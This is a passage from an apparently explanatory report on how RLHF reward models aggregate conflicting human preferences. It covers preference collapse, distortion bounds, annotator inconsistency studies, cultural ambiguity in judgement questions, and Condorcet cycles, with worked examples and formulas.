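A reward model that ranks B first still gives A a fairly high score. The next training step determines how much of that remains in the answers. For two answers, the exact solution given earlier becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who, according to the reward model, prefer $y_1$, and $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, $\beta = 1$ keeps a 70–30 split as it is, while $\beta = 0.1$ turns it into odds of about 4,800 to 1.

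In the grief example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B, the trained model would produce B roughly 95% of the time. Most people would then usually get an answer they like less than A, even though B's score is only modestly higher.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". With no penalty, a 51–49 split is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. Their main concern, however, is that the reference model can also cause collapse. If the reference model gives $y_1$ 99 times as often as $y_2$, and 70% of annotators prefer $y_2$, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained model still gives $y_1$ about 98% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would weaken the reference model's influence but amplify the annotators'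 split. A developer could find a value that reproduces the annotators' split on this prompt, but the next prompt would need a different value.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities that the reference model gave them. One answer was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which usually makes longer answers much less probable. These probabilities apply to particular strings of words, and two answers can express the same opinion at different lengths, so a large gap between them doesn't show that the model has dropped anyone's view.

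Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a reward for varied output. In its ideal form, the model produces each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which reproduces the reward model's predicted split for every pair. The plain version doesn't produce natural text, so they apply it only to answers that are likely enough under the reference model and keep the usual penalty elsewhere. This version reduced their measure of the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 with Llama, and from 1.16 to 0.68 with OPT. It also made the text less fluent. In one setting, Llama's answers became about twice as long and its text less predictable.

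In the grief example, matching the split would produce B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, although every annotator prefers B to C. It can also favour the group whose taste can be met in more ways. If 60% prefer concise answers but the model can write ten verbose versions for every concise one, each concise version is 1.5 times as likely as each verbose one. Concise answers then make up only 13% of the total. Xu and colleagues found this kind of failure in simulations of another method designed to match people's choices.

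### What anonymous choices can't reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure, including the Borda count, can in general use anonymous comparisons to recover how much each answer is worth to people on average, however many comparisons there are. Shirali and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a population made up of several types of user, each with its own scores.

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can rank B above A even when A has the higher average score, because the rate at which people choose an option levels off as their preference for it gets stronger. Suppose 30% of people prefer A to B by 4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, and 70% prefer B to A by 1 point. On average, A is ahead by 0.5 points. But the first group picks A 98% of the time and the second 27% of the time, so A wins only 48% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model ranks B higher.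 The strength of the first group's preference has little effect because a person can't choose A more than 100% of the time. The same 48% could come from a population in which everyone is almost indifferent.

A second comparison from the same person helps tell such populations apart. In the report's opening example, 70% of the first population always choose A and 30% always choose B, while everyone in the second chooses A seven times out of ten. If asked again, people in the first population always repeat their choice, while those in the second repeat it 58% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In practice, the second question could be about a different pair, as long as the developer knows that the same person answered both. A ranking of three or more answers also links several choices to one person.

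Shirali and colleagues use such linked comparisons to correct DPO. Standard DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of an average person. The resulting error depends mainly on how widely people's preferences vary, and a second choice from each annotator provides information about that variation. The correction is approximate, but the developer only has to record which comparisons come from the same annotator.

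With much richer data, in which every type of user judges every pair, Shirali and colleagues can construct a training loss that leads to exactly the right model. But this loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, so it discards most of the information. They prove that no loss that trains the model directly can use the rest and still be correct. To use all the data, developers would have to fit separate reward models first, which takes more resources.

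These results take the average score as the target, a choice Shirali and colleagues defend with another proof. Comparisons reveal only differences in score, so adding 10 points to all of one group's scores changes none of its choices. That addition could still change which answer a rule such as "help whoever is worst off" picks, but not which answer a weighted average picks. However, the Bradley–Terry model infers strong preferences from consistent choices, and people may also choose consistently because they read carefully. A group of distracted annotators with strong views would therefore appear to care very little, and the average would give their views too little weight.

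### Detecting disagreement without names

A reward model can learn that people disagree about an answer even without information about who they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. An answer that divides people tends to lose to weak answers and beat strong ones more often than an answer everyone finds average, so the model gives it a wider range.

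They tested this on early Anthropic data in which some comparisons were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on both.

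The new version detected the mixture. The answers themselves explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate datasets but only 53% for the combined one. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, one variant scored the harmful reply higher in only 13.4% of cases. It also scored the more helpful answer to harmless prompts higher 66.2% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary reward model (68.2%).

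The two sets of instructions differed far more than the views of two cultures usually do, and the researchers did not go on to train a chatbot. Judging answers by their worst ratings also gives the strictest group something like a veto. That is appealing for blocking bomb-making instructions, but it would also work against a religious answer that 40% of people love and others dislike.

### How much satisfaction can pooling lose?

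*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much satisfaction an alignment method can lose. It assumes that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any permitted model could achieve to the average satisfaction the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average satisfaction they might have had.

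The bounds depend on how sharply people choose, written $\gamma$ here. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the penalty above.) They are built from the quantity

$$D=\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

If people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\gamma$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is 2.34.

| Method | Limit on departing from the reference model | Worst-case distortion |
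|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many answers | None | At least $D$ |
| Nash learning, which needs no single score | Any | $D$ |
| RLHF or DPO | None | More than $D$, at most $D^2$ |
| RLHF or DPO | Some | Can grow exponentially with $\gamma$ |

The first row is another consequence of choices levelling off. Suppose 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At $\gamma = 4.6$, the two groups' preferences cancel out, and every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer gives about 2.3 times the average satisfaction of any other, but a method that uses only these comparisons can't identify it.

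RLHF does worse when it has to stay near a reference model. In the construction behind the last row, most comparisons involve a popular answer C that the reference model almost never gives. The trained model can therefore choose only between A and B, whose scores come almost entirely from comparisons with C. A few people strongly prefer B to C, which raises B's score above A's, even though A is worth far more on average. If the two answers in each pair are also not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

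These are worst cases that Gölz and colleagues constructed, not estimates of what any real chatbot loses. The exponential result also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of the current model's own answers, though doing so makes it harder to include answers the model rarely writes.

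The same arithmetic applies to public leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, as Chatbot Arena did. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often than others, and that such rankings are sensitive to which models are compared with each other.

### One label per pair

RLHF works surprisingly well in practice, given all these flaws in pooling. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Developers usually collect only one judgement of each pair, so every recorded comparison is 100–0 rather than a split such as 60–40. They prove that a reward model trained on such data gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

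This fits with the Borda result, because an answer that beats all its rivals 100–0 has the most wins possible and therefore the highest Borda count. For the Borda result, however, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the shares in the data reflect the whole population, while *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* treats one person's choice as the full record for a pair.

That changes what "Condorcet winner" means. It is now the answer that won every recorded comparison, which may not be the answer most people prefer. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator judges each of the three pairs in the grief example:

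- **A wins both its comparisons** with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.
- **B wins both** with a probability of 40%, because it always beats C and beats A four times in ten.
- **The labels form a cycle** in the remaining 24% of cases, and all three scores come out equal.

The reward model correctly finds the winner among the labels, and that winner is B slightly more often than A. If one annotator judged all three pairs, the winner would be that person's favourite, which is A 60% of the time.

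A reward model also learns from many prompts at once and gives similar answers similar scores. If thousands of prompts about grief each had one label per pair, a network that recognised the three kinds of answer would in effect be trained on the 60–40 split again, and would probably go back to scoring B highest. The theorem is most relevant to prompts that have little in common with others, for which one label provides little information anyway.

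*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* also proposes that, when a dataset has several labels per pair, developers take a majority vote on each pair and train on the result as if it were a single label. In the grief example, A then wins two comparisons, B one and C none, so A comes first. This ranking follows the Copeland rule, which orders options by the number of rivals they beat and always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

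However, majority voting can be worse for a minority than ordinary pooling. It turns a 51–49 split into 100–0 before the reward model is trained, and in this example it replaces an answer that everyone ranks first or second with one that 40% of people rank last. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* concludes that choosing the right winner isn't enough, because a language model produces a distribution of answers. It proposes a further test of whether that distribution is fair to subgroups, and standard RLHF fails it.

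### Reweighting the comparisons

Other researchers keep the pooled reward model and change how much each comparison counts. One reason is that a reward model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this can happen even with the best fit, for models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Training on majority votes makes these models match a consistent majority ranking, but they can still contradict a unanimous preference.

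In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how this can happen. Disagreement between annotators keeps the feature weights from growing without limit, so the model has to trade features off against each other. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different answers, have the most influence on this tradeoff. Suppose many pairs differ greatly in length and a few differ slightly in both length and politeness. The best fit may put nearly all the weight on length and misrank the few pairs that also differ in politeness, even if every annotator agrees on them.

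A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two units if the size of their weights is suitably capped. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The proofs use specially constructed answers, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

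Weighted-sum models always respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every combination of feature differences evenly and all differences count as equally large. Developers can equalise the size of the differences by rescaling them in the loss, and could even out the coverage by giving rare kinds of comparison more weight or collecting more of them. The November 2026 version of Hollender and Kraiczy's work proves that these models can still violate majority rankings, even with perfectly even data, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits the pair with a reweighting that respects such rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that strict majority rule is desirable here anyway, because a shift from 49% to 51% would switch the model entirely from one group's taste to the other's.

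A different reweighting, which Hollender and Kraiczy credit to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, makes the Bradley–Terry loss robust to near-duplicate answers. This would keep a developer from accidentally changing the ranking when the language model writes the same answer many times.

Dong and colleagues identify a limit that reweighting can't remove. They split a reward model's error into one part that comes from failing to distinguish between answers and another that comes from disagreement no single score can represent. Better reward models don't remove that disagreement. In the grief example, a reward model that doesn't distinguish secular comfort from religious comfort makes only the first kind of error. One that does distinguish them has to give them scores, and no scores can fit all the conflicting choices. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the first error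 fell and the second rose as the representation became more detailed, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Limited data or imperfect training probably explains this, because more detail can't in itself worsen the best possible fit when a model could leave it unused.

Reweighting also requires deciding what counts as balanced data. Counting every kind of answer equally gives a rare religious reply as much influence as a common secular one, while weighting answers by how often the model produces them preserves the model's existing tendencies. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether any neutral standard exists for making that choice.

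## Does one person judge consistently?

Pooling causes trouble even when every annotator has firm preferences, and real annotators also contradict themselves. Someone may prefer answer A to B in the morning and B to A in the afternoon, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Records like these can have three causes, and they affect a reward model differently:

- **Random error.** The annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this. If annotators pick one answer 73% of the time and then start deciding one comparison in five by tossing a coin, the share falls to 68% and the fitted gap in score from 1 to about 0.78. The scores move closer together but keep their order, as long as errors are equally common for every pair.
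- **Context.** The annotator applies different standards on different occasions, perhaps because of what she read just before. Each judgement makes sense where she made it, but a reward model without that information is trained on contradictions.
- **A stable circular preference.** The annotator would go round the same circle every time, even in the same context. No set of scores can represent this.

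### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known demonstration of cycles in individual people's preferences in 1969. He used five gambles in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. In 2007 dollars, they ran in equal steps from a 7-in-24 chance of \$28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of \$22.40. Eight people chose between the two gambles in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to keep them from remembering their earlier answers.

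Tversky thought that people followed a rule of thumb, choosing the bigger prize when two gambles were about equally likely to win and the better chance when the chances clearly differed. Someone who follows this rule picks \$28.00 over \$26.60, \$26.60 over \$25.20, and so on down to \$22.40, because the chances of winning neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24. But she picks \$22.40 over \$28.00, because the difference between their chances is obvious.

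Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and some people's majorities formed cycles. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that such majorities don't prove a circular preference. In their example, a professor meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching that day. From nearest to farthest, the places are:

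| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though she ranks the places consistently by distance each day.

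Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test, which checks whether someone's choices could come from any mixture of consistent rankings. If a person picks A over B on 90% of days and B over C on 90% of days, she must do both on at least 80% of days, and on those days she must also prefer A to C. In general,

$$P(A\succ C)\ \geq\ P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)-1$$

where $P(A\succ B)$ is the share of occasions on which she picks A over B. Someone who picked A over C only 70% of the time would break this limit, even though her majorities form a neat ranking. The professor's choices just satisfy it, since 1/3 = 2/3 + 2/3 − 1.

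### Do the cycles survive better tests?

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight people broke the limit somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Tversky had selected these eight from 18 volunteers because a screening task suggested that they were prone to cycles. A Bayesian reanalysis from 2005 had supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out mixtures of consistent rankings as a possible explanation.

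They then ran a new experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as 40 film rentals. Only two of the 54 sets of choices broke the limit significantly, fewer than the three or so expected from a 5% false-alarm rate. They conclude that there is little evidence of circular preferences. But both violations came from the same student, and each had a probability below 1% of arising by chance, so that student may have been a real exception.

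The test also misses some cycles. If someone has a stable circular preference but makes a mistake in a third of her choices, she will produce exactly the same two-thirds majorities as the professor and will pass.

The professor's preferences are consistent, but her choices are still a problem for RLHF. Her majorities form a circle, so a reward model would give all three places the same score unless its input included the day of the week. Context that developers don't record can therefore cause as much trouble for a reward model as a real cycle.

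The psychologist Michael Birnbaum separates error from preference by repeating each question within a short session and assuming that people's true preferences stay the same in between. Some of his tests used gambles like these, in which someone draws a coloured marble and each colour is equally likely:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | \$15 | \$15 | \$3 |
| Y | \$10 | \$10 | \$10 |
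| Z | \$27 | \$5 | \$5 |

X pays more than Y for two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z for two, and Z pays more than X for two. Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In one study, 22 people answered each question 60 times. Most were consistent, but one person's choices fitted this rule, and six others showed some circular preferences. In a later study with 220 students, Birnbaum estimated that about 3% of preferences were circular. That was more than error could explain, but far below the 14% found earlier with the same gambles.

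The later study also suggests that asking people a series of questions can change their answers. Some questions offered a choice between a certain \$8 and a gamble that paid \$10, \$9 or \$8, so the gamble could never do worse. Among students who usually chose safe options, an estimated 45% really preferred the certain \$8. Birnbaum suspects that they had learned, over a long run of choices between safe and risky gambles, to look for the safe one without comparing the prizes.

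*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times instead. People usually take longer over close decisions and make more mistakes in them. If mistakes caused the cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice. In two earlier gambling experiments, however, 54% and 90% of the apparent cycles consisted entirely of choices that were fast for the person making them. If speed were unrelated to cycles, the figure would be about one in eight.

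Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analysed the same data more strictly, without relying on a particular model of error, and concluded that many of the cycles were real. In the most common cycles, which resembled Tversky's, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them all in a single choice. They consider the debate settled, which is a bold claim because their argument depends on mistakes being slow, and people who click without thinking are both fast and unreliable. Still, a careless person would have to make the same mistake in most repetitions of a choice to produce these results.

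The evidence as a whole suggests that most people rank gambles consistently and that a minority have truly cyclic preferences, mainly with gambles designed to produce them. These experiments used gambles because their prizes and probabilities are easy to control and people can face the same pair dozens of times. The experiments didn't test how people judge chatbot answers or moral questions.

Something like Tversky's rule could apply to text. Suppose there are five answers, each slightly more accurate and slightly less pleasant to read than the one before. An annotator who overlooks small differences in accuracy would pick the more pleasant answer in each neighbouring pair but might still prefer the most accurate answer to the most pleasant one. Ordinary preference data can't show whether this happens, because the same person would have to judge every pair in the cycle, preferably more than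 once. Slider ratings like PRISM's can't show it either, because any set of numbers can be put in order.

### Rating the same answer twice

Error and context effects are easier to look for, because researchers can check whether an annotator repeats a judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two datasets, guided by older survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment's "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate".

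Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. The table's examples come from PRISM, and in each one the same person rated the same answer more than once.

| Type | What happens | Example and scores out of 100 | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must respond | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
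| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what she notices | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the response cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
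| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection is a bad person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

In 44 cases found in PRISM, someone gave the same reply from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Of these cases, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

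They classified each case by reading the exchange and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes. Some of these ratings may instead reflect context. PRISM's participants saw several replies at a time, so they could have rated a plain greeting higher beside clumsy replies than beside better ones.

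These 44 cases also don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores in more than half of comparable cases, but this figure is doubtful because it seems to include ratings of different models' replies to the same message, which ought to differ. With four replies to each opening message, PRISM's 8,011 conversations would contain about 48,000 such pairs, close to the 43,933 "similar pairs" in one of the study's counts. Even among the 136 conflicting pairs from which the 44 cases came, only 65 involved identical replies.

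The results from the second dataset, PluriHarms, are easier to interpret. In this dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered the same except for wording. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. For a pair of requests for help with dangerous tampering at a nuclear reactor, one annotator rated one request 100 and the other 0.

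Large differences were rare (5%) for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but common (24%) for the reactor requests. Annotators therefore seem more consistent when they can easily tell what a request involves. The average ratings of the two reactor requests also differed by 15 points. Random error would have cancelled out in the averages, so many people apparently found one wording more dangerous. But this evidence comes from only three pairs of requests, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

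### Would filtering remove minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. A developer might want to remove such annotators if inconsistent ratings are mostly noise.

This result doesn't come from repeated ratings. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

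$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\mathrm{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio is the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme divided by the average variance of equally large random samples from all of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rated requests within the theme similarly.

This may have little to do with self-contradiction. Suppose one annotator gives five privacy requests 80 points each, while another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, depending on how much harm each could do. If the two use the scale similarly elsewhere, the second annotator looks more inconsistent, even if she would give the same ratings a year later.

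To simulate a small annotation project, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". They drew from everyone, from the half with the lower ratios, or from the half with the higher ratios. The verdict differed from the one reached by drawing from everyone on 17 requests with the lower-ratio half and on 11 with the higher-ratio half. They don't give the number of requests in this simulation, so these counts can't be matched to the 18.6%. Some verdicts would probably change with any half of the annotators, and a comparison with random halves would show how many.

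The filter can remove a point of view along with the noise. Annotators with higher ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But the filter also excludes many of the people who see less harm in the requests, and perhaps those who judge case by case. If leniency is a minority view, filtering makes it even less represented in the data.

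Demographic groups seem less at risk. Among 97 annotators, ethnicity, sex, age, education, income, politics and the importance of religion barely predicted the ratio. But the analysis of PluriHarms didn't include nationality, and people who share an unusual view may not share a demographic profile. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Having annotators rate the same items again would be a fairer test. Someone who rates a request 20 every time, while everyone else rates it 80, is consistent and would stay in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, the repeats add \$250 to a \$5,000 project. Even this test would count against someone torn between two standards, such as her parents' and her colleagues', so a low score is a reason to look at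 the items before dismissing the person.

### A steady answer to a different question

An annotator can judge consistently and still answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job in another city. One annotator always prefers the reply that compares salaries and rents, and another always prefers the one that asks how the user's parents would manage. The two may disagree about what matters in life, or only about what kind of help a chatbot should give.

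If such readings differ by culture, a comparison between countries mixes differences in values with differences in what a word means. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, say a question lacks measurement invariance if groups interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite earlier research that often found this problem in surveys, but they present no cross-cultural data on the word "helpful".

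Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because each annotator interprets it in her own way each time. Researchers can interview annotators about how they decide, or look for items that groups judge differently even when their members judge other items alike. Developers can also replace "helpful" with narrower questions about accuracy, completeness or kindness. That makes the data easier to interpret, but the developer then decides which qualities count.

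*Whose Norms?* includes a human study that shows how much people's answers can depend on the question they are asked. The researchers gave 200 people in five countries short scenarios in which a local custom conflicted with someone's personal preference. In one, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, as custom requires, or leave some food to show satisfaction. For each scenario, participants said what they would do and what most people there would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the personal preference over the custom.

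| Participants' country | What I would do | What is appropriate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

Brazilians would depart from custom more often than they thought proper, while South Africans would follow it more often than they thought necessary. Brazilians therefore look the most relaxed about custom in what they would do, and South Africans in what they consider appropriate. Individualism doesn't explain the pattern, because Brazil scores lowest of the five countries on a standard index of it, yet Brazilians would exceed what they thought proper by the most.

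Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the study found that the gap between the two questions varied significantly by country. Equal amounts of random error in both answers would not produce that variation. The figures are group averages, though, so they don't show how many individuals gave two different answers.

Judgements also varied with the setting. The country where a scenario took place was a better predictor of whether people followed custom than the participant's own country. Age and gender had no significant effect. This is partly to be expected, since scenarios in different countries involve different customs, some easier to ignore than others. Participants agreed with each other least about scenarios in their own country. They often recognised the custom there but felt free to depart from it, whereas they tended to defer to customs in distant countries.

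These choices were about etiquette, not chatbot answers, but annotators face a similar ambiguity when a user asks how to behave at a dinner. If the instructions say only to pick the better reply, one annotator may pick the advice she would follow herself and another the advice her neighbours would approve of. Outsiders judging the replies may also agree more than local people would, partly because they don't know when locals ignore the rule.

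## Can a group's preferences form a cycle?

Even if every annotator has a consistent ranking, a majority can prefer A to B, a different majority B to C, and a third C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785.

### Three consistent groups

Suppose a user asks whether to take a better job abroad while an ageing father stays behind. Answer A puts the user's career first, B puts the duty to the father first, and C puts the user's friendships at home first. The annotators fall into three equal groups, which rank the answers from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB.

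| Comparison | Groups that prefer the first answer | Share of annotators | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | ABC and CAB | 67% | 50% |
| B or C | ABC and BCA | 67% | 50% |
| C or A | BCA and CAB | 67% | 50% |

Each of the three answers beats the next in the cycle by two to one. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, as it does for any evenly balanced cycle. It then predicts an even split on every pair, just as it would for people who couldn't tell the answers apart.

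When the three have equal scores, the next training step does not favour any of them, and the penalty for departing from the reference model keeps their proportions unchanged. A model that mostly gave career advice would continue to do so, even though two-thirds of annotators prefer C to A.

An imbalance in the data is enough to make the trained model favour one answer. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, the scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. Suppose the reference model gives all three equally often and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. The trained model then gives A 75% of the time, C 20% and B 5%. Nobody's preferences have changed, and a different imbalance would have put B or C first.

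Better data wouldn't settle which answer should win, because whichever one the model always gives, two-thirds of people would prefer one of the others.

### Why no scores can reproduce a cycle

Score gaps work like differences in height. Someone who walks from A to B to C and back to A ends at the height where she started, so the gaps cancel out:

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0$$

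If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a scoring system that gives the preferred answer in each pair the higher score would need the gaps A − B, B − C and C − A all to be positive. This is impossible because the three gaps add up to zero. The proof doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, so it applies to any system that gives each answer a single score.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) uses the same identity to split preferences into a part that scores can reproduce and a circular remainder. This remainder can exist even when the majority preferences form no cycle. In an example adapted from the paper, 88% of annotators prefer A to B, 88% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. The majorities rank the answers ABC, and so does the Bradley–Terry model, but it predicts 73%, 73% and 88% for the same three comparisons.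 A reward model can therefore wrongly estimate how divided people are even when it gets their ranking right.

The converse also holds when a reward model only has to give the majority's choice in each pair the higher score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, that if no pair is tied, a reward model can do this exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

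If there is no cycle, we can find suitable scores by starting with any answer and repeatedly moving to one that a majority prefers to the current answer. The path can never return to an earlier answer, so it ends at one that beats all the others. That answer gets the top score, and repeating the process with the remaining answers gives the lower scores in order.

Liu and colleagues also prove that checking every set of three answers is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If D also beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D form a cycle.

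The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but standard training may not find them. In the earlier example of the grieving user, the majorities form no cycle, yet training with the Bradley–Terry loss gives the mixed answer a higher score than the secular one, even though most people prefer the secular one.

### Do more answers make a cycle inevitable?

The second theorem is about how likely cycles are. Liu and colleagues imagine $m$ annotators who each rank the same $n$ answers, drawing their rankings independently from one probability distribution. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, which they call the Luce model, each answer $y_i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator picks her favourite with a probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on:

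$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\cdots\succ y_n)=\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_n}\times\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_2+\cdots+\lambda_n}\times\cdots\times\frac{\lambda_{n-1}}{\lambda_{n-1}+\lambda_n}$$

If the number of annotators is fixed at three or more and the weights stay between two positive limits, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers, $n$, grows. The chance is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive numbers that don't depend on $n$.

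The proof is simple for three annotators when all rankings are equally likely. Any given three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18, and non-overlapping sets of three do so independently. Thirty answers can be divided into ten such sets, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least $1-(17/18)^{10}\approx 44\%$. With 300 answers it is at least 99.7%. With only four answers, a more typical number for annotators to see, it is at most 22%, because four answers contain only four sets of three.

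Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost always fail to represent human preferences. Their own ranking model doesn't support this, as one of their lemmas shows. They prove that drawing a ranking from the Luce model is equivalent to running a race. Each answer gets a random finishing time, which tends to be shorter if its weight is larger, and the order of finish is the ranking. Whether A finishes ahead of B has nothing to do with the other runners, and the probability is

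$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}$$

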